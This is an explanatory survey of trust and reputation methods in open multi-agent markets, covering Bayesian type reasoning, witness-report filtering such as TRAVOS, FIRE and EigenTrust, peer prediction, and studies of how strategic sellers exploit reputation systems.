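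This buyer reacts to the order of deliveries and failures as well as their totals. It leaves after two failures in a row, but not after two failures with a delivery between them, because under its assumptions the delivery proves that the seller had not yet turned. It can still leave a seller that never turns, since such a seller has a 21 per cent chance of failing twice in a row at some point in 100 deals.

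In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) call this approach the type-based method. A type specifies how a partner would act after any history of dealings. The agent starts with a list of possible types and a probability for each. After each action by the partner, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each type's probability by how likely that type was to take that action and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff under the updated probabilities.

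The method goes back to the game theorist John Harsanyi, who in 1967 used types to analyse games in which players have private information. AI researchers use it for ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with partners it has never coordinated with. *RecBayes* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which of several known teams an agent had joined, even though the agent could not observe its teammates' actions directly. In *ReCollab* (2025), a language model identifies the teammate's type.

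The buyer whose first report never arrived can use the same method to decide what to do next. The failure left the four dispositions about equally likely. Suppose the seller agrees, just this once, to send a second report before the buyer pays. An opportunist has a reason to deliver, because it won't be paid otherwise. An incompetent seller still fails half the time, and a malicious one always fails.

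| Seller's disposition | Probability after the first failure | Chance of delivering if paid afterwards | Probability if the report arrives | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 22% | 95% | 36% | 3% |
| Incompetent | 27% | 50% | 24% | 32% |
| Opportunistic | 24% | 95% | 40% | 3% |
| Malicious | 27% | 0% | 0% | 63% |

If the report doesn't arrive, the buyer can be fairly sure that the seller is incompetent or malicious, and that better payment terms won't help. If it arrives, the buyer can rule out malice but can't tell whether the seller is honest or an opportunist, because both would have delivered. To find out which, the buyer has to pay in advance again, which gives the seller another chance to steal.

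Opportunists deliver only 10 per cent of orders paid in advance, so the seller now has a 50 per cent chance of delivering, and the buyer loses an average of 1.0 on the deal. If the seller does deliver, the chance that it will do so again rises to 77 per cent, and each further deal is worth an average of 1.75. Because the buyer has only a 50 per cent chance of reaching that position, the first deal isn't worth the expected loss if the buyer needs just one more report afterwards. If it needs two or more, it should pay in advance.

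### Planning to learn

A buyer that considers only the next deal would reject this test. One that plans ahead assigns each action a value made up of two parts:

value of an action = expected payoff now + expected value of later choices, given what the action reveals

Researchers call the general problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, an agent makes a series of decisions without being able to directly observe some relevant facts, such as whether a seller is honest, so it must rely on probabilities. BLADE estimates these probabilities but doesn't use them to plan. Regan and colleagues left that for future work.

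Irissappane, Oliehoek and Zhang (2015), in *Scaling POMDPs For Selecting Sellers in E-markets*, describe a buyer that can gather information, buy from a particular seller or buy from nobody. They argue that short-sighted methods are unsuitable for choosing sellers because they can't put a value on information. The difficulty is the amount of computation, since ten sellers that may each be good or bad give 1,024 possible combinations, and every additional seller doubles the number. An earlier method could handle only about ten agents. Irissappane and colleagues handled about a hundred by splitting the problem into many small ones and combining the recommended actions.

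*Sequential Decision Making with Untrustworthy Service Providers* (Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2008) uses a simpler approximation, which adds a bonus to each option equal to the expected gain from learning the truth about it. Suppose a buyer knows that its usual seller delivers 70 per cent of the time, which makes a deal with it worth 1.0. A newer seller has delivered once, so by the beta formula it has a 67 per cent chance of delivering, and a deal with it is worth 0.67. The usual seller looks better for the next deal, but there is a 51 per cent chance that the newer one's true rate is higher.

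If the buyer could learn the newer seller's true rate, it would switch only when that was an improvement, and would gain an average of 0.81 per deal. Adding this bonus to 0.67 gives 1.48, so the buyer tries the newer seller. The bonus is only a rough guide. It exaggerates how much the buyer learns by assuming that one deal reveals the seller's true rate, but it also counts the benefit for only one later deal, when there may be many.

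Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues tested the method in the setting of the Agent Reputation and Trust competition, where programs sell information to clients and can buy information from rivals that may give poor answers. Their program easily beat every finalist from the competition's first two years, including the program that won both times.

### When the right type isn't on the list

Reasoning about types can do worse than simple counting if the agent doesn't consider the partner's real type. Suppose a buyer considers only two possibilities: an honest seller that delivers 95 per cent of the time and a malicious one that never delivers. A single delivery permanently rules out the malicious type. If the seller then starts to cheat, the buyer will explain every failure as bad luck and keep paying indefinitely. In the earlier example, an agent using the plain count would have stopped after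 13 betrayals.

The buyer can catch this error by checking whether the type it favours could plausibly have produced the seller's record. A seller that delivers 95 per cent of the time has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of failing on three particular deals in a row. Albrecht and colleagues developed a statistical test that an agent can run during its dealings to judge whether its assumed type explains the partner's actions. If the test shows that the list of types is wrong, the agent still has to find a better explanation or fall back on a cautious rule.

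Albrecht and colleagues found in simulations that the starting probabilities could also have a significant effect on payoffs, even in the long term, and that the size of the effect depended on how far ahead the agent planned. More evidence may not correct a bad starting guess, because the guess influences whom the agent deals with and therefore what evidence it gets.

### Early bad luck and lasting distrust

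Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, explain how learning from experience creates a bias against options that look worse at first than they really are. They call this the hot stove effect. An agent that overrates a partner keeps dealing with it and discovers the mistake, but an agent that underrates a partner stops dealing with it and learns nothing more about it.

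The bias can be large even when the agent calculates correctly. Suppose a buyer gives every stranger one order, then uses the plain beta formula and pays only when the estimate is above 0.6. If the honest seller, which delivers 80 per cent of the time, first fails on the first, second or third deal, the estimate falls to 0.33, 0.5 or exactly 0.6, and the relationship ends. The seller has a 51 per cent chance of completing all three deals. Including later runs of bad luck, the probability that the buyer eventually abandons the seller is 54 per cent.

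If the buyer starts with counts of 4 successes and 1 failure, the probability that it abandons the good seller is much lower, about 11 per cent. But it now pays twice before giving up on a seller that never delivers, and loses 12 instead of 6. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off more generally: an agent that learns more slowly or less precisely is less likely to reject good options hastily, but stays longer with bad ones.

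The bias can appear even if the agent doesn't avoid a partner completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that tries an option twice, then tries it ten more times if the average result is positive but only once more if it is negative. The results have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.14 and is below zero in 59 per cent of cases, because ten further results dilute a lucky start more than one further result dilutes an unlucky start.

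Denrell also proves that the bias remains if the learner gives recent results more weight. Learners that use Bayes' rule correctly avoid the bias on average. But if the results and starting beliefs are normally distributed, most of these learners end up with an estimate below the average they started from, while a minority end up far enough above it to balance them.

The same thing seems to happen to people. In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) showed participants short videos of strangers and asked them to decide whether to trust each one in an economic game. Participants greatly underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Those who learned how every stranger behaved became less cynical than those who learned only about the strangers they had trusted. A software agent could get similar feedback by observing deals it didn't take part in, if the market makes the outcomes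 visible.

Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting rule reduces the counts only when a new result arrives, so it can't restore trust in a seller that the buyer has stopped dealing with. The buyer could instead reduce the weight of evidence as time passes. Suppose the buyer starts with counts of 4 and 1, and any evidence it adds loses a tenth of its weight each week. A seller dropped after two failures would rise back above the threshold after two weeks and get another chance, whether or not it was a cheat.

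Such second chances are worth more to a buyer with few alternatives. A buyer with many other good sellers to choose from loses little by wrongly dropping one, although the seller loses a customer. If only two sellers can do the job, the same mistake may harm the buyer for years.

### Small test deals

A buyer can limit its losses while learning whether a seller is honest by starting with a small order. Suppose it orders a sample report at a tenth of the normal size and price. It gains 0.4 if the seller delivers and loses 0.6 if it doesn't. If half the strangers in a market are honest and the rest never deliver, a full-sized order loses an average of 1.0, so the buyer would normally stay away. If it tests first, it loses an average of 0.1 on the sample but can then place a full order with the honest half, for an overall average gain of 1.9 per stranger. With these payoffs, testing is worthwhile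 as long as more than 12 per cent of sellers are honest.

That calculation assumes that cheats fail the test. Delivering the sample costs a seller 0.5 and earns it 0.6, so even a cheat makes a small profit by passing, and it can then steal the 6 from the full order. If every cheat does this, all sellers pass, and the buyer still faces even odds of being cheated on the full order. A buyer that places the full order because the seller passed would have done better not to test at all. Some cheats deliberately build up a good record so that they can steal from a larger order later.

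A larger test would tempt more cheats to reveal themselves, but the buyer would lose more to each one. The buyer can at least avoid reading too much into small orders by weighting each deal by its value, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest. Ten deliveries at a tenth of the normal size then count as one full delivery and give an estimate of 0.67, instead of the 0.92 they would give if all deals counted equally.

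Small jobs may be easier than large ones, so an incompetent seller might produce a good two-page sample and then fail at a full report. Teacy and colleagues recommend judging a partner separately for each type of obligation, because its past performance under similar obligations is the best guide to how it will perform. The most informative test is therefore a small version of the same task with the same difficulties, which isn't always possible to arrange.

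A buyer that expects to work with a seller for a long time can spread the cost of testing it over many deals. In an open system, many buyers need a given seller only once, so they learn whether it is honest too late to use the information themselves. Other buyers might still benefit if these buyers are willing to share what they learned.

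## When should an agent believe what others say about a partner?

A witness report is a third agent's statement about its own dealings with the partner being judged. A buyer that learns too late whether a seller is honest can still tell the next buyer. In an open system most potential partners are strangers, so witness reports are often the only evidence a buyer has. They also accumulate faster than one agent's experience, because 60 buyers that have each dealt with a seller once together hold as much evidence as one buyer would gain from 60 deals.

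Pooling reports in this way works only if the seller treats all buyers alike and the witnesses tell the truth. Teacy and colleagues name both conditions and expect neither to hold widely. A seller may take more care with customers it values. A witness may praise a seller it works with or disparage one it competes with, and several witnesses may agree on the same lie. Honest witnesses can also mislead, because one buyer may count a late delivery as a success and another as a failure.

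Many buyers never report, since reporting takes effort and helps only others. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, cite a large sample of eBay sales from 1999 in which people left feedback on more than half of the transactions, more than self-interest would predict. But they add that raters may hold back bad reviews out of kindness or fear of retaliation. If every satisfied buyer reports and only half the disappointed ones do, a seller that delivers 60 per cent of the time appears to deliver 75 per cent.

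### Five colluders against a short record

Suppose a buyer has dealt with a seller three times, with two deliveries and one failure. The beta formula gives an estimate of 3/5, or 0.60, which is exactly the trust threshold for the market report. Five witnesses then lie on the seller's behalf, each claiming ten good deals and no bad ones. If the buyer adds their claims to its own record, it has 52 successes and 1 failure, and the estimate rises to 53/55, or 0.96.

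A cautious buyer might count each deal a witness reports as a tenth of one of its own. The five reports then add 5 successes instead of 50, and the estimate is 8/10, or 0.80, which is still high enough for the buyer to pay. If the seller recruits 50 colluders instead of 5, the estimate returns to 0.96. A fixed discount also reduces the weight of honest reports by the same factor, so the buyer loses much of the benefit of asking.

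Ignoring reports that differ from the majority doesn't help when most of the reporters are lying. Teacy and colleagues point out that this can easily happen with a new seller. If nobody has dealt with it yet, only agents with a reason to lie will report on it.

### Checking witnesses against what happened next

TRAVOS discounts each witness's reports according to how accurate its earlier reports were. It sorts reports into five bands by the delivery rate they imply: 0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4, and so on. A witness's report of ten good deals and no bad ones implies a rate of 0.92, which is in the top band. The buyer looks up every deal it made after this witness gave it a top-band report, counts the successes and failures, and forms a beta distribution from the counts. The witness's accuracy is the share of that distribution that lies in the top band.

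A witness with no history has an accuracy of 0.20, because each band covers a fifth of the possible rates. If the buyer follows one glowing report and the seller fails, the accuracy drops to 0.04. One success and one failure give 0.10, and ten successes with no failures give 0.91.

The buyer then moves the average and standard deviation of the reported distribution towards those of a uniform distribution, which represents having no information. The lower the accuracy, the further they move. At an accuracy of 0.10, a report of ten good deals counts as about 0.34 of a good deal and 0.13 of a bad one. Five such reports raise the buyer's estimate from 0.60 to only 0.64, compared with 0.80 under the flat discount.

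This adjustment also limits the influence of witnesses that inflate their numbers. Under a flat discount factor of 0.1, a claim of 1,000 good deals would count as 100. In TRAVOS it counts as about 0.46 of a good deal and 0.20 of a bad one, hardly more than a claim of ten would.

Colluders can still raise the buyer's estimate of a seller by adding more witnesses, though this works less well. Fifty colluders with an accuracy of 0.10 raise the estimate to 0.70. Five colluders that the buyer has never heard from raise it to 0.67, so their first lie may well succeed. If that deal fails, the same five could raise the estimate for a similar seller to only about 0.62 next time.

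Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS on 101 simulated providers whose true success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The buyer had no experience of the providers and relied on 20 witnesses. Liars reported the opposite of what they had seen, so a provider with a success rate of 0.9 appeared to have a rate of 0.1. The researchers compared TRAVOS with a version of Jøsang and Ismail's system that ignores reports far from the average. When half the witnesses lied, both systems were more accurate than guessing 0.5 for every provider. When all of them lied, both were less accurate than guessing. Whenever there were liars, TRAVOS was at least as accurate as the other system. It also improved as the buyer checked more reports, while the other system did not learn from these checks.

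The learning takes time, however. In another test, the buyer had ten earlier reports from each witness to check, and half the witnesses lied. For a while, the buyer was less accurate when it combined the witnesses' reports with its own experience than when it used its own experience alone. This didn't happen with 20 earlier reports per witness, but few buyers in an open system will hear from the same witness 20 times and test the advice each time.

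TRAVOS also discards some useful evidence. A witness that always reverses the truth is as informative as an honest one to a buyer that has noticed the pattern, and a witness with stricter standards is informative to a buyer that knows how strict it is. TRAVOS treats both as inaccurate and discounts their reports. Discounting is safer against a liar, because the liar could start telling the truth as soon as buyers began to reverse its reports.

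Yu and Singh, in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management* (2003), use a simpler rule adapted from the weighted majority algorithm, a method for combining the predictions of several advisers. Each witness starts with a weight of 1. After the buyer has dealt with the seller itself, it multiplies the weight by

1 − (1 − β) × |what the witness predicted − what the buyer found|

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how harsh the penalty is. With β at 0.5, a witness that predicts 0.9 when the buyer finds 0.1 keeps 60 per cent of its weight. After five such errors it has 8 per cent left. The multiplier is never above 1, so a lost weight never recovers. An honest witness whose predictions are always off by 0.1, perhaps because its standards differ, keeps only 36 per cent of its weight after 20 updates.

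In this system a witness divides its belief between "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "don't know", and a lower weight moves belief into "don't know". Witnesses report only their own experience, so that a rumour cannot count several times. Buyers find witnesses through referrals, in which an agent that doesn't know the seller suggests others that might.

Yu and Singh simulated 100 agents. Ten reported the opposite of their true rating, ten exaggerated slightly upwards (reporting 0.5 as 0.55) and ten slightly downwards (reporting 0.5 as about 0.44). The average error of the buyers' predictions fell from 0.31 at the start to about 0.17 after 5,000 rounds and below 0.05 after 8,000. One agent made a query in each round, so each agent made about 80 queries in 8,000 rounds. By round 5,000, the average weight of the agents that reversed their ratings had fallen to about 0.2, while honest witnesses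 kept nearly all their weight. Most of the improvement came from learning whom to believe, since consulting six witnesses instead of one reduced the error only from 20 to 17 per cent.

The liars in this simulation were a minority and did not coordinate. Yu and Singh's rule for combining beliefs multiplies the uncertainty left by each witness, so many weak endorsements can produce a strong belief. If five colluders with a weight of 0.1 all vouch for a seller, the buyer's belief that it is trustworthy is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. With 50 colluders it is above 0.99, so learned weights protect the buyer only if they fall faster than the number of liars grows.

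### Limiting what each kind of evidence can do

*An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) describes the full version of FIRE, which combines four kinds of evidence. The first three are the buyer's own experience, reports from witnesses, and rules about roles, for instance that agents with the same owner are honest with each other, or that ordinary sellers deliver slightly less than they promise. The fourth is references, which are signed ratings that a seller collects from past customers and shows to new ones.

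FIRE works out a trust value from −1 to +1 for each of four kinds of evidence and takes a weighted average. Each value's weight is a fixed importance multiplied by a reliability between 0 and 1. Huynh and colleagues set the importance at 2 for the buyer's own experience and for roles, 1 for witness reports and 0.5 for references. Reliability rises with the number of ratings (0.5 for one fresh rating, 0.75 for two, 0.875 for three) and falls if the ratings disagree. A rating's weight halves every five rounds.

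Because reliability cannot exceed 1, extra witnesses soon stop adding weight. In the example with the colluders, a delivery scores +1, a failure scores −1, and all the ratings are assumed to be fresh. The buyer's own three deals average 0.33, with a weight of 0.97. The colluders' ratings average 1, with a weight of almost exactly 1. The combined value is 0.67, or a delivery rate of 84 per cent. Fifty colluders would have the same effect as five, and so would one colluder with ten invented deals. The cap stops a large number of witnesses from overwhelming the buyer's own evidence, but it is too high to keep the estimate near the threshold when that evidence is thin.

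Huynh and colleagues tested the model in a market like the one in their earlier simulation, but with 10 good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 unpredictable providers. Groups of 500 customers chose providers by different methods, and services were again scored from −10 to 10. The table shows the average value of a customer's first, fifth and tenth service with and without references.

| Evidence used | 1st | 5th | 10th |
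|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience and witness reports | −0.50 | 0.40 | 2.57 |
| Own experience, witness reports and references | 0.71 | 5.02 | 5.89 |

References helped so much because they were available immediately, while customers had to search for witnesses through chains of acquaintances. In a separate comparison, FIRE customers received 5.53 from their tenth service, and customers of SPORAS, a central system that pools everybody's ratings, received 3.62. SPORAS did worse even though, after ten rounds, it was using an average of 15.55 ratings for each judgement and FIRE 3.28. Service in this market got worse with distance, so a faraway customer's honest rating could be wrong for a nearby one. SPORAS counted all ratings equally, whereas FIRE gave most weight to the customer's own ratings.

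Every agent in these tests told the truth. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic in an open system and leave lying for later work. Their results therefore show the value of combining honest evidence, but provide little evidence of how well the method would resist agents that lie.

References are especially open to manipulation because a seller shows only its best ones, and a digital signature proves who wrote a reference but not that the deal took place. Showing only the best references did little harm in the simulation because ratings were on a scale. A bad provider averaged below zero, and even its best rating was seldom high. But in a market where a seller either delivers or doesn't, one that delivers a fifth of the time can show ten perfect references after about 50 deals.

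### Trust that passes from one agent to another

A buyer can't use any of these methods to decide how far to believe a witness it has never heard from. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina base this decision on ratings from the rest of the network. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where malicious users offered fake or damaged files. Each user's computer, called a peer, rates the peers it downloads from. The algorithm gives more weight to a peer's ratings if other peers trust it, and weights those peers' ratings in the same way.

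Peer i begins with a score for each peer j, equal to the number of good downloads from j minus the number of bad ones. It replaces negative scores with zero and divides by the total, so that its scores add up to 1:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0)

Here s is the original score and c the rescaled one. Every peer now has a single vote to divide, so claiming 10,000 good deals brings no more influence than claiming ten. The algorithm then updates every peer's global trust value, t, again and again:

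new tⱼ = (1 − a) × Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ + a × pⱼ

The first term adds up the votes for peer j, each multiplied by the current trust in the voter. The second term gives a fixed share of trust, a, to a few pre-trusted peers, such as those run by the network's designers. The values pⱼ set how that share is divided among them and are zero for all other peers. If a is zero and the process settles, the result is the principal eigenvector of the matrix of votes, which gives the algorithm its name. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the trust values settled in fewer than ten rounds.

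A network of four peers shows why the second term matters. P gives its whole vote to A. A gives 0.8 of its vote to P and 0.2 to X, which once sent A a genuine file. X and Y are colluders that vote only for each other. The table shows each peer's final trust if all four start with equal trust. In the cases with pre-trusted peers, a is 0.2.

| Peer | No pre-trusted peers | P is pre-trusted | P and X are pre-trusted |
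|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| A | 0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| X (colluder) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Y (colluder) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

Without pre-trusted peers, a fifth of A's trust goes to the colluders in every round and none comes back, so they end up with all the trust. If P is pre-trusted, they keep about a quarter. They would have none, whatever their number, if A had never voted for X. If one of the pre-trusted peers is a colluder, the group gets 63 per cent.

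Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network with 63 good peers, 3 of them pre-trusted, and a varying number of malicious peers that sent only fake files and voted for each other. When 40 per cent of peers were malicious and users picked sources at random, about 87 per cent of downloads were fake. With EigenTrust, around 10 per cent were fake, including some from good peers, which mistakenly sent a fake file 5 per cent of the time.

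Other strategies worked better for the attackers. In a network with 53 good and 20 malicious peers, the malicious ones did the most damage when they sent genuine files half the time, which made 28 per cent of all downloads fake. Attackers could also divide the work, with some peers sending only genuine files and giving all their votes to others that sent only fakes. A group could then spread 5,000 fake files while supplying about 400 genuine ones, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker mixed the two. The scheme exploits EigenTrust's main assumption, that a peer which provides good files also gives honest ratings.

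The peers also compute the trust values themselves. Several peers calculate each value, and a majority vote settles disagreements. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a group making up more than 40 per cent of the network could corrupt this vote. A single attacker might reach that share through a Sybil attack, by running many identities at once.

Pre-trusted agents are harder to choose in a market. A file-sharing network has designers who probably want it to work, but agents with different owners may not agree on anyone, and whoever chooses them has considerable power over reputations. A buyer could start from sellers that have served it well, but then every buyer would need its own calculation. Trust values are also relative. A value of 0.15 means that a peer holds 15 per cent of the network's trust, not that it delivers 15 per cent of the time, so a buyer can use it to rank sellers but can't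 compare it with a threshold of 0.6.

### Paying for honest reports

The methods so far judge reports after witnesses have given them. Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues developed, tries to give witnesses an incentive to report honestly. A rating site could pay for accuracy if the truth later emerged, but often the truth never emerges, so the site can only compare each rating with other ratings.

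Paying raters to agree with each other would not ensure honest reports. In Miller and colleagues' example, a product is equally likely to be high or low quality. A buyer has a good experience 85 per cent of the time with a high-quality product and 45 per cent of the time with a low-quality one. After a bad experience, a buyer should think the product is probably low quality, but the next buyer still has a 54 per cent chance of a good experience. A rater paid for agreement would therefore report a good experience after having a bad one.

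Peer prediction treats each rating as a forecast of another rater's rating. If the first rater reports "good", the site calculates a 71 per cent chance that the second will also report "good". If the first reports "bad", the chance that the second will report "good" is 54 per cent. The site then pays the first rater according to the probability that the forecast gave to the second rater's actual report. The payment can be the natural logarithm of that probability, which is always negative, but the site can add a constant so that no rater owes money. Before any constant is added, a rater with a bad experience expects −0.69 from reporting it and −0.75 from reporting a good one, provided the other rater is honest.

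Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Unfortunately, there are other equilibria. The table gives a rater's average score for three ways of reporting, depending on what the other rater does.

| Other rater | Report honestly | Always report "good" | Always report "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | **−0.63** | −0.66 | −0.67 |
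| Always reports "good" | −0.44 | **−0.34** | −0.62 |
| Always reports "bad" | −1.08 | −1.24 | **−0.77** |

In each row, a rater's best reply is to do the same as the other rater. In two of these equilibria, the ratings give no information about the product. Worse, raters earn more when everyone always reports "good" than when everyone is honest. Five colluders scored against each other would collect the highest possible payment for praising their seller. The site can avoid this by sometimes trying the product itself and scoring raters against what it finds. Honesty is then the best choice, as in the first row, but the site has to pay for the products it tries.

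The payments can also compensate raters for the effort of forming an opinion. A rater that makes no effort and always reports "good" scores only 0.024 less than an honest one. If judging the product properly costs 0.1, the site must multiply all the payments by more than 4 to make the effort worthwhile. The gap between the highest and lowest payment is then about 3.7, a large risk for such a small task. Even with these larger payments, a disappointed buyer would lose less than 0.3 on average by reporting "good", so a cheat that takes 6 from each victim can easily cover that loss with a bribe.

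Miller and colleagues intended the method mainly for products whose quality doesn't change. The payments depend on a link between one rater's experience and the next rater's, and they note that a seller could break this link by varying its service strategically. The site must also know in advance how common good and bad products are and how often each kind satisfies its buyers.

### A common test

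These methods are hard to rank because their designers tested them in different simulations. Teacy and colleagues measured errors in estimated success rates, Huynh and colleagues the value of services received, and Kamvar and colleagues the share of fake files. The witnesses also ranged from wholly honest to wholly dishonest. In *A specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed* (2005), Fullam, Klos and colleagues observed that researchers had produced many trust models without a shared direction or benchmark, and proposed a common platform for experiments and competitions.

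The competitions let programs from different research groups face each other instead of opponents chosen by their own designers. But they rank whole programs, which must also decide what to buy, what to charge and how honestly to answer their rivals. A program can win because it plans well, even if its method of judging witnesses is ordinary. The success of Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues' program is therefore evidence for planning at least as much as for any way of filtering reports. The ranking also depends on who enters, so a method that does well against programs written to win a game may do badly against a group whose only aim is to get one seller trusted.

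## How do strategic cheats exploit reputation systems?

A buyer that judges a seller by its record assumes that the record reflects the seller's disposition. A strategic cheat builds a good record on purpose, because buyers are then more willing to pay it. The cheat makes sacrifices to build this reputation and chooses when to use it up by cheating.

### Why a cheat delivers at first

Suppose ten buyers will each order one market report from the same seller, and each buyer can see how the earlier orders went. The seller earns 1 by delivering a report and 6 by keeping the payment without delivering, and a single theft ends its business. If it steals from the first buyer, it earns 6. If it delivers nine reports and steals the tenth payment, it earns 15. As long as another order is coming, the seller earns more by delivering now and stealing later.

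Buyers can work this out too. The tenth buyer won't pay if it knows that it is the last and that the seller considers only its own payoff. The seller then has no later order to protect when it deals with the ninth buyer, so it would steal from that buyer, and the ninth buyer won't pay either. The same argument applies to each earlier buyer, back to the first, so no trade takes place.

The economist Reinhard Selten found this problem in a story about a chain store that faces a possible rival in each of several towns. The store might fight the first rivals at a loss to frighten off the rest. But in the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the threat fails there and then, by the same reasoning, in each earlier town.

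Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that the unravelling depends on rivals knowing for certain what the store wants. If there is a small chance that the store enjoys fighting, an ordinary store has a reason to fight early on, to keep rivals from ruling out that it is the aggressive kind. In one of their examples, a one-in-a-thousand chance keeps rivals away as long as more than ten towns remain.

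By the same reasoning, trade in market reports can recover. Suppose some sellers always deliver and the rest are opportunists. The last buyer pays only if the chance that the seller is honest is above 0.6. The second-to-last buyer can accept a lower chance, because an opportunist will sometimes deliver to keep its reputation. In equilibrium, the opportunist delivers just often enough that a delivery raises the estimated chance that it is honest to 0.6. If the chance of honesty is p before the delivery, the overall chance of delivery is p / 0.6, which is above 0.6 when p is above 0.36. With n buyers left, the required chance of honesty is 0.6ⁿ.

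If there are ten buyers and only 10 per cent of sellers are honest, opportunists always deliver to the first five buyers and may start to steal from the sixth. If 80 per cent are honest, opportunists deliver nine reports and steal the tenth payment. The early buyers benefit because they receive real reports from sellers that would have robbed them in a one-off deal. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this kind of model in an experiment and report that it seemed to predict behaviour well.

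In an open system, a seller often knows when its last round will be and the buyers don't, so they keep paying and the seller can steal from all of them at once before it leaves. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) found signs of this on eBay, where sellers received more negative feedback just before they left than over their whole time on the site. A seller's first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5 per cent into a decline of 8 per cent. Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster and hurt sales much less. This is consistent with sellers taking less care once they have less reputation to protect, but some may have been failing businesses whose service was getting worse.

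A very good reputation can also weaken the incentive to behave well. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), after a long run of good results, customers are so sure of a firm that one bad result hardly changes their opinion, so the firm can safely stop making an effort. The seller that kept 13 payments after 20 honest deliveries also took advantage of how slowly a good reputation falls.

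### Five ways to spend a reputation

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, describe five weaknesses that a cheat can exploit using nothing but ordinary sales.

Many systems count all ratings equally, whatever the size of the deal, a weakness Kerr and Cohen call value imbalance. Suppose a seller repeatedly delivers nine reports at 6 each, then takes payment for a large one priced at 60 and doesn't deliver it. Its ratings are 90 per cent positive, although 53 per cent of the money it takes is for reports it never delivers. If the profit margin on delivered reports is one sixth, the seller earns 69 in each cycle, while an honest seller would earn 19.

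Reputation lag is the delay between a theft and the rating that reveals it. If buyers can't tell for 14 days whether a report is coming, a seller with five orders a day can take 70 payments before the first bad rating appears. The seller makes 420 by delivering none of the reports, compared with 70 by delivering all of them.

The initial window is the period before a buyer has learned which sellers to avoid. In a market of 1,000 buyers that rely only on their own experience, a cheat can steal 6 from each, or 6,000 in total, even if no buyer pays it twice.

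A seller that is about to exit no longer needs its reputation. If it has earned 100 by delivering 100 reports, it can take another 120 by keeping the payments for its last 20 orders without delivering the reports.

Re-entry means returning under a new name. The beta formula gives a seller with three thefts and no deliveries an estimate of 0.20, while a new account starts at 0.50, or at 0.80 if buyers expect most strangers to be honest.

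A cheat can also space out its thefts so that it never has to leave. Suppose a buyer uses the beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9 and pays whenever the estimate is above 0.6. Once a seller has built up a good record, it can deliver two reports, take payment for a third without delivering it, and repeat this indefinitely. The estimate never falls below about 0.61, so the buyer keeps paying. On every three orders, the seller earns 8 instead of the 3 an honest seller would earn, and the buyer gains 2 instead of 12.

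### How the trust models fared

Kerr and Cohen simulated a market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers over 1,000 days. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed one of the strategies being tested. Buyers found out after 14 days whether a seller had delivered. They always reported truthfully and could see everyone else's reports, so the trust models had better information than they would usually have in practice.

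Three of the five models were Jøsang and Ismail's beta system, TRAVOS, and Yu and Singh's system. In the fourth, by Tran and Cohen, each buyer learned only from its own purchases. The fifth was Kerr and Cohen's own design, Basic Trunits, in which a seller must set aside trust units in proportion to the value of each sale. A seller that delivers gains units, one that doesn't deliver loses the units it set aside, and one without enough units can't sell.

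The table shows the average profit of a seller using each strategy over the second half of the simulation, as a percentage of an honest seller's profit. A figure above 100 means that cheating was more profitable than honesty.

| Strategy | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Deliver for 45 days, cheat for 15, re-enter | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
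| Deliver small orders, cheat on large ones | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
| Always cheat, then re-enter | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
| Run many accounts, never cheat | 332 | 307 | 318 | 492 | 521 |
| Use the three planned cheating strategies at once | 6,765 | 288 | 613 | 723 | 578 |

Four of the five models made random cheating unprofitable, the test that designers of trust models had usually used. None of them withstood every planned cheating strategy.

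Profit margins explain part of the result. An honest seller kept a quarter of the price after paying for the goods, while a cheat kept all of it. A cheat therefore needed a quarter of an honest seller's sales to earn as much. Against the beta system, sellers that always cheated and then re-entered sold 57 per cent as much by value as honest sellers but made more than twice the profit.

These sellers also advertised every product, including ones they couldn't supply, which made it harder for buyers to find and stay with an honest seller. The beta system and TRAVOS resisted sellers that delivered for 45 days and then cheated, apparently because buyers had already identified good sellers and preferred them to newcomers.

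TRAVOS did worse than the beta system against all three planned cheating strategies, although both use the beta distribution. TRAVOS gave little weight to witnesses until they had proved accurate, which only slowed learning because every witness in the market was honest. Kerr and Cohen also suggest that TRAVOS buyers stopped listening to others once they had enough experience of a seller, so they missed warnings that the seller had begun to cheat.

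Basic Trunits dealt well with cheating on large orders because those orders put more trust units at risk. But new sellers received some units to start with, so a cheat could use them up, open another account and receive more.

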